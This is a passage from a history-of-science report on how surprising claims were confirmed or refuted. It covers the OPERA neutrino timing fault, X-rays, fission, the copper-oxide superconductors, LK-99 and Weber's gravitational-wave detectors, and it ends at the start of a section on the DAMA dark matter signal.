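| Of these, collisions depositing over 25 GeV | 25 | 18 | almost none |
| Electron–positron pairs along the beam | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

If Cohen and Glashow's theory was right, the neutrinos' excess speed had to be at least 2,000 times smaller than OPERA's figure. *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2011) recalculated the energy loss by two methods and confirmed Cohen and Glashow's formula at relatively low energies.

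The radiation argument depended on assumptions, chiefly that energy and momentum are conserved in the usual way and that the excess speed changes little with energy. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (Brodsky and Gardner, 2011) described a kind of faster-than-light neutrino that would escape the constraint. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (Evslin, 2011), a conference talk from that autumn, discussed another possibility, in which neutrinos and electrons share a top speed that exceeds that of light only inside dense matter. This would also explain why the supernova's neutrinos, which crossed mostly empty space, showed no such excess speed. These models were contrived, but they show that some theorists worked on the claim while most of their colleagues doubted it. The radiation argument also could not be used to find the fault in OPERA's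 equipment.

### The loose connector and the fast clock

In early December 2011, after the year's beam had ended, the OPERA team measured the fibre's delay again and found it 73 ns longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February, the team had traced the difference to an optical connector that was not fully screwed in.

The loose connector made the neutrinos look early by delaying OPERA's master clock. It let less light through to the clock's receiver, so the receiver's electrical signal rose more slowly and took longer to reach the level that triggered the clock. The clock therefore ran 73 ns behind. The team corrected each event for the fibre's old delay of 40,996 ns when the real one was about 41,069 ns, so every neutrino's recorded arrival time was 73 ns too early. After the team tightened the connector, the delay returned to within 2 ns of its 2006 value.

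The team also found that the master clock's oscillator ran fast by about one part in eight million. The clock took a time signal every 0.6 seconds and gained up to 74 ns between signals. This made neutrinos look late, by an amount that depended on when in the cycle they arrived. The error had therefore hidden part of their false lead over light.

CERN made both faults public on 23 February 2012, in a statement reprinted in Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). CERN said that one fault would increase the measured effect and the other would reduce it, and that both needed further tests with a short-pulsed beam. At that point nobody outside the team could rule out that the neutrinos were even faster than OPERA had claimed.

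### Muons through the mountain

A connector that was loose in December 2011 may not have been loose in 2009, when the team began collecting neutrino data. To check, the team needed a record of how its clock had performed over several years, and it found one in the cosmic rays that had passed through its detector.

A second experiment, the Large Volume Detector (LVD), stood about 160 m from OPERA and had been running since 1992 to detect supernova neutrinos. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce muons, which can pass through a great deal of rock. Towards the town of Teramo, the mountain is thin enough for some muons to enter almost horizontally, and about one every four days went through OPERA and then LVD. The two groups had been comparing their records to study large cosmic-ray showers, but instead found 306 single muons that had crossed both detectors.

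A muon takes about 540 ns to travel from OPERA to LVD, so a constant gap between the two recorded times would have meant that neither clock had shifted. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, reported these gaps, which also include a fixed offset between the two systems:

| Period | Muons | Average gap (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
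| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

LVD's three clocks had agreed with one another throughout, so the shift was in OPERA. It began around August 2008, before OPERA collected any of the neutrino data behind the claim, and ended when the OPERA team restored the fibre connection. Agafonova and colleagues put the shift at 73 ± 9 ns, almost exactly the delay the team had measured in the fibre.

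That agreement is slightly lucky, because the paper's normal period includes the summer of 2008, when the average was halfway between the two levels and the fault may have started. Without that summer, the shift is about 92 ns, roughly two standard errors above the fibre's 73 ns. But the step is still clear in the table, and the check did not depend on CERN, the satellite link or the 730 km distance.

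### The neighbour's clock

ICARUS also recorded neutrinos during the short-pulse run, but its team missed the first days because of a fault in an early-warning signal and ended up with only seven. In March 2012, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that these arrived 0.3 ns earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 ns and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0 ns.

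The ICARUS result was more useful for locating OPERA's fault than a wholly separate experiment would have been. ICARUS used the same pulses, the same record of proton timing at CERN and the same satellite link as OPERA, but it had its own detector and had calibrated its own underground fibre in December 2011. OPERA's neutrinos from those pulses were 62 ns early and ICARUS's were on time, so the fault had to lie in the part of the timing chain that OPERA did not share. Sharing the rest of the chain also made ICARUS a weaker test of neutrino speed, since a fault in the satellite link would have misled both groups.

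In July 2012 Adam and colleagues published a corrected result. The neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 ns and a systematic one of about 8 ns, which is consistent with the speed of light. Correcting for the fibre removed about 73 ns from the November figure, and the other corrections, mostly for the oscillator, added back about 22 ns. After correction, the 20 short-pulse neutrinos arrived 1.9 ns late, with an uncertainty of 3.7 ns.

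In June 2012, CERN announced that OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and Borexino had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light, using a second short-pulse run that May. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012), published in December, reported OPERA's measurement from that run. In the United States, the MINOS experiment at Fermilab reported a preliminary result in June that also agreed with the speed of light.

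By then OPERA had new leaders. Tension in the collaboration had grown since the announcement, and the heads of its research groups had held a vote of no confidence. The vote failed, but the spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned on 30 March 2012. Ereditato complained that others had "excessively sensationalized" the results. He had a point about the coverage, and the team's paper was careful. Still, the team could have remeasured the fibre before going public, but did so only ten weeks afterwards.

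### What the checks cost

Governments had paid for the beam, the tunnel and the detectors years earlier, for other purposes. The short-pulse run took two weeks at about a sixtieth of normal intensity, so its main drawback was the loss of the ordinary neutrino data that CERN could have produced in that time, roughly 5% of a normal year's beam. Cohen and Glashow's paper took a few pages of algebra, and ICARUS's search for the missing energy used events it had already recorded.

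The easiest decisive check was probably to compare the muons recorded by OPERA and LVD. By the end of 2010, nine months before the announcement, the two detectors had recorded 55 muons before the shift in OPERA's timing and 135 after it, enough to show a step of about 70 ns. The comparison needed only an exchange of files and some analysis, but nobody made it in time because nobody suspected the clock.

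Physicists elsewhere could not check the timing so easily. Fermilab had to improve MINOS's timing system before it could give a useful answer. The claim was refuted within nine months largely because three other detectors happened to be in the same laboratory as OPERA. If OPERA had been the only detector there, outsiders would have had only the theoretical argument and the supernova evidence against a six-sigma result, unless the team had found the connector problem anyway.

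### Had physicists already made up their minds?

Most physicists who commented in September 2011, including the Nobel laureates Steven Weinberg and Carlo Rubbia, expected someone to find a mistake. On this view, the checks were a formality, and physicists rejected the claim so quickly because it was implausible.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a physicist gives odds of 1 to a million that neutrinos travel faster than light, and thinks one careful timing experiment in a hundred has a hidden fault large enough to make them appear to. OPERA's result is then about 100 times more likely if neutrinos are faster than light than if they aren't, which raises her odds to 1 to 10,000, so she can reasonably still disbelieve it. The one-in-a-billion chance of a statistical fluke hardly matters to her, because hidden faults are so much more common. Even a ten-sigma result from the same equipment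 would leave her odds at about 1 to 10,000.

A second physicist, who starts at odds of 1 to 99, is at about even odds after the announcement. MINOS adds a little support, because in 2007 it had measured an excess about twice as large as OPERA's. That result was only 1.8 sigma from the speed of light, but it was about three times as likely if OPERA's excess was real as if there was none. If neutrinos really arrived 58 ns early, ICARUS could have measured them arriving on time only through an error of its own, of nearly the same size and in the opposite direction. If she gives that a chance of 1 in 500, and thinks ICARUS would probably have measured the speed of light if neutrinos traveled at that speed, its seven neutrinos cut her odds by a factor of more than 400. So the tests were strong enough to persuade someone who did not share the general disbelief.

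Disbelief also led the team to find the connector, which had been loose for more than three years and would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If the oscillator's error had been three or four times larger, the two faults would have cancelled, OPERA would have reported that neutrinos travel at the speed of light, and probably nobody would have checked the equipment. Because expected results get less scrutiny than startling ones, the agreement of several detectors in 2012 was stronger evidence than OPERA's corrected figure alone.

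Prior implausibility is a serious alternative to cheap, decisive tests as an explanation of quick rejection, because it also fits how quickly the four claims were rejected. Faster-than-light neutrinos and cold fusion conflicted most sharply with established physics, and each lost mainstream support within a year. N-rays in 1903 and polywater in 1969 were easier to believe, and both lasted longer. But the two claims rejected quickly also faced the most decisive tests: cold fusion did not produce the expected neutrons, and ICARUS timed the neutrinos. Defenders of N-rays, by contrast, blamed doubters' eyesight, and doubters of polywater had too little of it to analyse. Four cases cannot separate the two explanations, especially since all four claims were false. Claims that sounded just as unlikely but turned out to be true make a better comparison.

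## Surprising claims settled within months: X-rays, fission and superconductors

Cheap, decisive tests should have helped scientists quickly accept some surprising true claims as well as reject some false ones. X-rays in 1896 and nuclear fission in 1939 are examples of such acceptance. The same kinds of measurements confirmed a surprising claim about superconductors in 1986 and refuted another in 2023.

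### X-rays, 1895–1896

On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physics professor at Würzburg in Germany, was passing electricity through an almost airless glass tube in a dark room. According to Linda Hall Library's *Wilhelm Röntgen* (2024), he had covered the tube with lightproof cardboard but still noticed a piece of paper glowing, which was coated with a fluorescent chemical. Over the next seven weeks he tested what would stop the invisible rays. They passed through a thousand-page book, but 1.5 mm of lead nearly blocked them. He published his findings on 28 December.

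Röntgen's *On a New Kind of Rays* named everything another physicist would need: a large induction coil for the high voltage, any of three common types of vacuum tube, black paper, and a fluorescent screen or a photographic plate. Virtually every physics laboratory already had similar apparatus, according to Siemens Healthineers' *Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen*, so others could easily confirm the rays. On 11 January the British medical journal *The Lancet* published an almost dismissive comment. A week later it conceded that the discovery would cause "quite a revolution", according to the Nobel Prize's *A helping hand from the media*. *Nature* printed an English translation of the paper five days after that.

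Röntgen first detected X-rays by eye, as a faint glow in the dark, much as the N-ray observers did a few years later. He soon used photographic plates to confirm much of what he had seen on the screen, "so as to exclude the danger of error". The plates did not have to be in a dark room, because the rays passed through their cases.

Röntgen's photographs showed the shapes of hidden objects, including the bones of his wife's hand, a set of weights in a closed box, and a compass card and needle inside a metal case. Blondlot also had photographs, but they showed only a spark that looked brighter on one side of a plate than on the other. A timing error could explain that difference in brightness, but not an image of a compass needle. A picture of the inside of a closed box is likely if penetrating rays exist and almost impossible if they do not, so one good plate was a decisive test.

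Röntgen was also careful with negative results. To see whether prisms bent X-rays, he filled thin mica prisms with water and with carbon bisulphide, and sent ordinary light through them for comparison. The light shifted by 10 mm and 20 mm, but the X-rays did not shift. Aluminium and hard-rubber prisms gave images that might have shown a slight bend, and he called that result uncertain.

Physicists had owned the equipment needed to test Röntgen's claim for years before he made it, but they had no reason to run the test until then. In February 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, at the University of Pennsylvania, accidentally made an X-ray image of some coins. According to World History Encyclopedia, he complained to the supplier of the plates about the shadowy shape and filed the image away. He understood it only after Röntgen's paper appeared.

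Physicists quickly confirmed that X-rays existed, but they did not yet know what the rays were. Röntgen wrongly suggested that they might be longitudinal waves in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. The question stayed open until 1912, when Max von Laue and his colleagues showed that crystals scatter X-rays as expected of very short light waves.

### Fission, January 1939

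Physicists had much stronger reasons to reject nuclear fission. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom, and physicists had never seen a neutron knock anything heavier than an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) out of a nucleus. In *On the belated discovery of fission*, Pearson (2015) reports that, under the accepted theory, a uranium nucleus was 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split in half than to emit an alpha particle. Hahn and Strassmann published on 6 January 1939 and warned that they might have been misled by a series of strange coincidences.

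The theory gave such an extreme figure because it assumed that a neutron struck one small cluster inside the nucleus and left the rest undisturbed. The figure of 10⁴⁵³ measured how strongly the theory excluded fission, not whether the theory was reliable. A physicist who allowed a 1% chance that the assumption was wrong for uranium should therefore not have treated fission as impossible.

Lise Meitner, Hahn's long-time collaborator, had fled to Sweden that summer. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, found a better theory by picturing the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron makes the drop wobble. In a nucleus with as many protons as uranium, the repulsion between them nearly cancels the surface tension, so the drop can stretch and break in two. They calculated that the fragments would fly apart with about 200 MeV of energy, supplied by the mass lost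 in the split.

The energy released by fission made a cheap test possible. An ionisation chamber collects the charge that a fast particle knocks loose from a gas, and more energetic particles give bigger pulses. The alpha particles that uranium emits on its own carry only 4 to 5 MeV, while each fission fragment would carry roughly 100 MeV. If neutrons split uranium nuclei, uranium in a chamber near a neutron source should therefore give much larger pulses than its alpha particles do, and these pulses should stop when the experimenter removes the source.

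Frisch saw the pulses in Copenhagen on Friday 13 January, after a sceptical colleague, George Placzek, urged him to look. By then the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was on his way to the United States with the news. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes what followed. A Columbia University team saw the pulses on 25 January, and teams at Johns Hopkins University and the Carnegie Institution saw them on 28 January. In Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper. He got the details by telegram on the morning of 31 January and saw the pulses that afternoon.

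The first three American teams knew what to look for but not that Frisch had already succeeded, because his letter did not reach Bohr until 2 February. Herbert Anderson, then a graduate student at Columbia, told the American Institute of Physics that Enrico Fermi, newly arrived from Italy, suggested putting some uranium on the electrode of Anderson's ionisation chamber and taking it down to the cyclotron. "Things weren't very hard to do in those days," Anderson said.

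Theory had already persuaded some people. Frisch explained the idea to Bohr on 3 January, ten days before the experiment, and Bohr agreed within five minutes. The pulses mattered more for people like Placzek, who had heard the same explanation and still doubted it.

### The test nobody ran in 1935

The idea that uranium could split was more than four years old by then. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that the new radioactivity came from elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack almost immediately pointed out that the group had not ruled out that the nucleus had broken into several large pieces. Fermi knew of her suggestion but neither tested it nor published a reply, which this report counts as ignoring it.

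Pearson judges that the ionisation experiment was no harder in 1935 than in 1939. Emilio Segrè, a member of the Rome group, later suggested that the group had not followed up Noddack's idea because she and her husband had damaged their credibility by wrongly claiming to have discovered element 43. She had also published in a journal that few physicists read.

Fermi came close to detecting fission while looking for alpha particles. He wrapped his uranium in thin aluminium foil to block the low-energy alpha particles it emits naturally, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the huge pulses and blamed bad electronics. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium, and Meitner told him to throw the result in the garbage can. Nobody tried to refute Noddack between 1934 and 1938.

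### Szilard and the moonshine

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the autumn of 1933, while pondering a remark by Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist. On 11 September Rutherford had told the British Association that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as limiting this to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". According to Backreaction (2011), *Nature* left out the qualification and reported that such hopes were "the merest moonshine".

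Rutherford had a good argument against getting useful energy by firing protons at lithium. Each reaction released about 17 MeV, but only about one proton in 100 million caused one. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the protons would carry roughly six million times as much energy as the reactions released. The argument did not apply to neutrons, which have no charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. Rutherford saw this, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy.

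Szilard thought some element might release two neutrons for every one it absorbed. The number of neutrons would then double at every step, and after 80 steps it would reach about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But he did not know of any such element. The main example in his 1934 patent passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, which required a particle made of two neutrons stuck together that nobody had observed. He also suggested that beryllium might release two separate neutrons, but that reaction uses up 1.67 MeV of energy. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data examines the patent in detail and concludes that it would have been reasonable to dismiss it at the time.

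British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they thought, correctly, that the reactions Szilard proposed would not work, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They had reasons for rejecting his examples, but his broader claim, that some element would work, had no cheap test. If a physicist gave it a 20% chance and thought all 92 known elements equally likely to be the right one, ruling out one element would lower her estimate only to about 19.8%. Szilard had also arranged for the British government to keep the patent secret, so few people could have looked for the element even if they had wanted to. He was still working through the elements, and had not reached uranium, when he heard about fission.

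### Counting the neutrons

Fission had given Szilard a candidate for a chain reaction, and in January 1939 he urged Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a second-hand version of the story in which Fermi explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Despite his doubts, Fermi began testing whether fission released neutrons.

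Looking for extra neutrons was harder than looking for pulses, because the experimenters had to flood the uranium with neutrons to split any of it and then detect the few extra ones that the splitting produced. Weart says the experiment took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and that only two groups were doing it: the Columbia group, and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Both had found extra neutrons by mid-March, about ten weeks after Hahn and Strassmann's paper. The Columbia group estimated about two per fission, and in April the Paris group estimated three to four. The true figure is about 2.5.

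The number matters because a chain reaction grows only if:

neutrons per fission × share of neutrons that cause another fission > 1

For a chain reaction to grow, more than half of the neutrons must split another nucleus if each fission releases two, or more than 40% if it releases 2.5. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, so at Columbia's estimate a chain reaction looked barely possible.

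These measurements made Szilard's idea credible but did not show that a bomb would work. Bohr, Fermi and Joliot all doubted that it would, and Weart notes that they were right about the bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. A cheap test had confirmed fission, but confirming that a bomb was possible took six years and one of the largest engineering projects of the war. Fermi's first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first test explosion followed in July 1945, after the US government had built an enormous industry to make the bomb material.

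Publishing the measurements also informed potential enemies. Szilard persuaded the Columbia group to delay its papers, but Joliot decided to publish, and *Nature* printed the French estimate on 22 April. Officials in Britain and Germany began to support uranium research soon afterwards. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that Joliot's publication prompted several national weapons programmes.

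Secrecy made errors harder to correct. In 1940 Columbia held back its finding that carbon absorbs few neutrons and is therefore suitable for building a reactor. German physicists measured the same quantity, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and turned to scarce heavy water instead. If Columbia had published its figure, they would probably have looked for their mistake.

### Copper oxides, 1986–1987

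A superconductor has no electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and it pushes magnetic fields out of itself. From 1973 until 1986, the highest such temperature on record was 23 K (−250°C). Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, then found that the resistance of a ceramic made of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen began to fall steeply at about 30 K. In April 1986 they submitted a paper whose title began with "Possible", and the journal published it in September.

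Resistance can also fall because a crystal changes its structure or because the electrical contacts are poor, so the resistance curve alone was not decisive. Expulsion of a magnetic field is much harder to explain without superconductivity. Shoji Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo made the ceramic and reported at a meeting in Boston in early December that it expelled the field. Paul Chu's group at the University of Houston had also reproduced the superconductivity. Confirmation took about three months from publication, and any solid-state laboratory with a furnace, ordinary chemicals and liquid helium could have tried to reproduce the result.

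The Zurich samples were mixtures, and only part of each was superconducting. The Tokyo group identified the superconducting compound, and purer samples of it showed the effect more strongly. If a contaminant had caused the effect, purification should have weakened it, as cleaning the tubes weakened the polywater effect.

Early in 1987 Chu, Maw-Kuen Wu and their colleagues replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and raised the transition temperature to 93 K. This made the test even cheaper, because laboratories could now use liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and costs far less than liquid helium. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October, about a year after their paper came out.

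### LK-99, 2023

On 22 July 2023 a group in Seoul that included Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim posted two papers on a lead mineral containing a little copper, which they called LK-99. They claimed it was a superconductor at normal pressure and temperatures up to 127°C. Their evidence included a sudden drop in resistance near 105°C and a video of a flake with only one end lifted off a magnet. The recipe needed only common chemicals and a furnace, and within days laboratories and amateurs in several countries were trying it.

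The recipe also explained the result. Its last step heats a lead sulphate mineral with copper phosphide:

5 Pb₂SO₅ + 6 Cu₃P → Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O + Pb + 17 Cu + 5 S

The long formula on the right is LK-99. For each unit of it, the reaction leaves behind 17 copper atoms and 5 sulphur atoms, which readily combine into copper sulphide, Cu₂S. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who had studied copper sulphide, recognised the temperature in the Korean graph. At about 104°C, the compound changes its crystal structure and its resistance drops sharply.

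Researchers at the Institute of Physics in Beijing measured copper sulphide alone and found that its electrical resistivity dropped by about a thousandfold or more. Their LK-99 samples, which contained copper sulphide, also showed a sudden drop. The change happened at a different temperature on heating than on cooling, which is normal for a change of crystal structure but not for a superconducting transition without a magnetic field.

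A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart ran the most decisive test by growing LK-99 crystals without sulphur. The crystals were transparent and purple, and their resistance was in the millions of ohms, so pure LK-99 is an insulator. A Peking University group explained the video by making flakes that also stood up at one end over a magnet and finding that they were weakly magnetic in the same way as iron. By mid-August, less than four weeks after the announcement, most specialists considered the matter closed.

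Some supporters of LK-99 kept pursuing the claim. In January 2024 a Chinese group reported signs of magnetic field expulsion near room temperature in a related material. In March Hyun-Tak Kim, a physicist who worked with the Seoul group, presented a version with added sulphur at an American Physical Society meeting. Neither report changed many minds. Each new variant is strictly a new claim, but it is unlikely to be true because the original evidence for this family of materials no longer holds up, and few laboratories will spend a month testing it without seeing a sample first.

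### Why these cases may mislead

| Claim | Made public | Test | Who could run it | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 28 December 1895 | Shadow photographs | Nearly any physics laboratory | About 3 weeks; true |
| Fission | 6 January 1939 | Pulses in an ionisation chamber | Laboratories with a chamber and a neutron source | 1 to 4 weeks; true |
| Fission releases neutrons | January 1939 | Counting extra neutrons | Very few groups | About 10 weeks; true |
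| Copper-oxide superconductors | September 1986 | Resistance and magnetic response | Solid-state laboratories | About 3 months; true |
| LK-99 | 22 July 2023 | Resistance, magnetic response, pure samples | Solid-state laboratories | Under 4 weeks; false |

Physicists confirmed the true claims about as fast as they refuted the false one. If they had rejected claims just because they sounded implausible, fission should have met years of resistance, since the accepted theory almost ruled it out. Fission is an imperfect example, though, because Meitner and Frisch had revised the theory to explain it before most physicists heard that barium had been found in irradiated uranium.

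The table cannot show how often a cheap test leads to a quick verdict, because these cases became famous partly by getting one. Suppose 100 startling claims could all have had cheap tests, but laboratories tested only 20, settled all of those within a year, and ignored the other 80. A historian who collected the well-known cases would conclude that cheap tests always bring quick verdicts, though only one claim in five got one. The historian also could not say how many of the other 80 were true. The same problem affects the four false claims discussed earlier, which are also famous because they collapsed.

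A fairer study would start with every startling claim published in *Nature* in, say, one year, regardless of how it turned out. The researcher would estimate the cost of a decisive test for each claim, then find out whether anyone ran one and how long the claim took to settle. If the study had ended in 1937, the researcher would probably have recorded Noddack's suggestion as untested, and historians remember it only because uranium does split.

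No laboratory checked whether uranium split in 1934, but at least five did in January 1939, even though the claim and the test were the same. By then Hahn, one of the world's best radiochemists, had found barium that he could not explain away, and Frisch and Meitner had calculated how much energy the fragments should carry. Noddack had offered only a possibility, with no measurement to support it and no predicted value to look for.

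## Slow and costly tests: Weber's gravitational waves and the DAMA dark matter signal

Noddack's suggestion went untested for four years although the test was cheap, so cost alone cannot decide whether scientists check a claim. Scientists did check two other claims even though the tests were expensive. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, and in 1997 an Italian-led group called DAMA reported a signal that looked like dark matter. Checking either claim meant building a detector and running it for months or years.

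### Weber's bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violently moving masses send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Around 1960, Weber, at the University of Maryland, began trying to detect these waves with aluminium cylinders that would ring when a wave of the right frequency hit them. *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) gives each cylinder's weight as 1.2 tons and its frequency as 1660 hertz. Weber needed sensors that could detect changes in a cylinder's length of about 10⁻¹⁶ m, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. He hung the cylinders on wire in a vacuum and used stacks of lead and rubber to keep out vibrations from the ground.

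Heat keeps a bar at room temperature vibrating, so a sudden jump in one bar's vibration is weak evidence of a gravitational wave. Weber therefore ran one detector in Maryland and another at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 km away, and looked for moments when both jumped together. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. An experimenter can estimate how many by shifting one record by a few seconds and counting again, because a passing wave would not produce coincidences between the shifted records. If the shifted records give 100 coincidences on average and the unshifted ones give 130, the excess is three times the expected random scatter.

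Weber claimed about seven events a day. According to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010), he said the probability that all the coincidences were accidental was incredibly small. He also found that the events peaked once every 24 hours, when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. This made his claim more credible at first, but it should have counted against it, because gravitational waves pass through the Earth almost unaffected and the peak should have come every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

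### Too much energy

Weber's events were about 1,000 times more frequent than calculations from Einstein's theory had led physicists to expect, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. If they came from the centre of the galaxy, they also required an enormous amount of energy:

energy of one event = energy per square metre at the Earth × 4π × distance²

A more sensitive search in 1982 could detect pulses of about 11,000 joules per square metre for each hertz of bandwidth, so Weber's pulses must have been at least roughly that strong. If they covered a band of only 10 hertz and came from a source 26,000 light years away that radiated equally in all directions, each event would have turned about half the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves. Seven events a day would have used up about 1,200 solar masses a year. At that rate, all the galaxy's stars would be gone in some 50 million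 years, but the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old.

The energy argument, like the neutron calculation for cold fusion, took little work, but it had more loopholes. The source might be much closer, the waves might cover a narrower frequency band, or something might focus them on the Earth. Peter Kafka, at the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics in Munich, reviewed the possible sources in 1969 and thought them all rather unlikely, as *Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society* (2020) records.

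Weber suggested that the bars might be more sensitive than anyone had assumed, because the metal might store energy in its internal structure and release it when a wave arrived. A weak wave could then cause a large jump. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this by feeding small pulses into its own bar for two months, and none grew large enough to detect. The group also sent five equal pulses in a row. It expected the first to use up most of any stored energy and so look larger than the last, but all five looked about the same size.

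### The rival bars

About ten groups tried to repeat Weber's results. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes several of the detectors. Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories built one that was more sensitive than Weber's and saw nothing in three months at 710 hertz. James Levine and Richard Garwin, at IBM, tuned theirs to 1695 hertz, close to Weber's frequency, and recorded a single pulse in six months, which was probably noise. The Glasgow group concluded that short pulses were too rare to account for Weber's events.

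Critics also found errors in Weber's analysis. He admitted that a mistake in a computer program had produced false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between one of his bars and another group's, but the records he compared were four hours apart because one clock was set to Greenwich time and the other to US Eastern daylight time. No wave could have set off both bars four hours apart, so the excess must have come from the analysis or from chance.

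Garwin and Levine suggested that Weber's analysis might have made noise look like a signal through the choice of threshold, the size a jump must reach before it counts. Changing the threshold changes the number of coincidences, so an experimenter who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the largest excess can find an excess in pure noise. Garwin and Levine showed this with a computer simulation, and Kafka showed it with real data. Weber denied having chosen his thresholds this way.

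By 1975 nearly everyone in the field agreed that Weber had not detected gravitational waves. Reaching that agreement took about six years, compared with a few weeks for LK-99.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists involved between 1972 and 1975 and used the case to argue that experiments alone could not have settled the dispute. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, summarises the argument from Collins's book *Changing Order*, which runs as follows:

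1. Nobody knows in advance whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, so nobody knows what a good detector should record.
2. To find out, physicists have to build a good detector and look.
3. They can tell that a detector is good only if it gives the correct result.
4. The correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, which is what they were trying to find out.

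Most instruments avoid this circle because people can test them on a known case. A new thermometer, for example, should read about 100°C in boiling water at sea level. In 1970 nobody had a known gravitational wave to test a bar detector with.

Weber criticised all six main experiments that contradicted him, and his critics found fault with five of them. The other bar detectors differed from his in their materials, frequencies, electronics or statistics, and any of these differences might have explained a failure to detect his signal. When Collins asked scientists how they decided whose work to trust, their reasons included the experimenter's personality, the size and prestige of his university, and his nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle who had done the experiment properly.

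Collins argues that the dispute ended because some critics chose to state their results forcefully. In a summary on Cardiff University's website, he writes that the negative results were ambivalent until Garwin published the first unambivalent statements, which seemed to prompt others to do the same. One critic told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace".

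The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagrees with Collins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out his argument that the critics had good evidence that their detectors worked. They put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. The groups also exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results.

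Weber replied that real gravitational waves might last longer than the test pulses. He preferred a "nonlinear" analysis program, which he admitted was worse at finding short pulses, while most of his critics used a "linear" one. The critics ran his kind of program on their own data and still found nothing. Drever searched for longer pulses and found none.

Collins replies that the calibration relied on an assumption. The test pulses pushed electrically on one end of a bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar at once. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to treat the two as equivalent. This is a fair point, but Weber did accept the calibration. A more stubborn claimant might have refused it, as Blondlot refused the sealed boxes.

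But the regress does not apply to the errors in Weber's own analysis. Both sides could agree that records taken four hours apart should show no excess, and that the programming error was a mistake, whether or not gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. Finding these errors could not show that no waves existed, but it removed most of the reason for thinking that Weber had found any.

The failed replications also counted for more together than separately. Suppose a physicist gives each rival bar only a 50% chance of detecting Weber's waves if they are real, and a 95% chance of finding nothing if they are not. One negative result then roughly halves the odds on Weber's claim, and six independent ones divide them by about 47. This calculation assumes the results are independent, but a linear program that missed the waves would have misled several groups in the same way. Running Weber's kind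 of program on the critics' data dealt with that problem. So Collins may be right that Garwin's bluntness affected when physicists changed their minds, but they had good reasons to change them.

### A signal that comes back every June

Astronomers infer from gravitational effects that the universe contains about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, but nobody knows what dark matter is made of. If it consists of particles that fill the galaxy, the Solar System is constantly moving through them, and a few should hit atomic nuclei in a detector. The Earth's orbital motion adds to the Sun's motion through the galaxy in early June and subtracts from it in early December, so the rate of hits should rise and fall slightly over the year.

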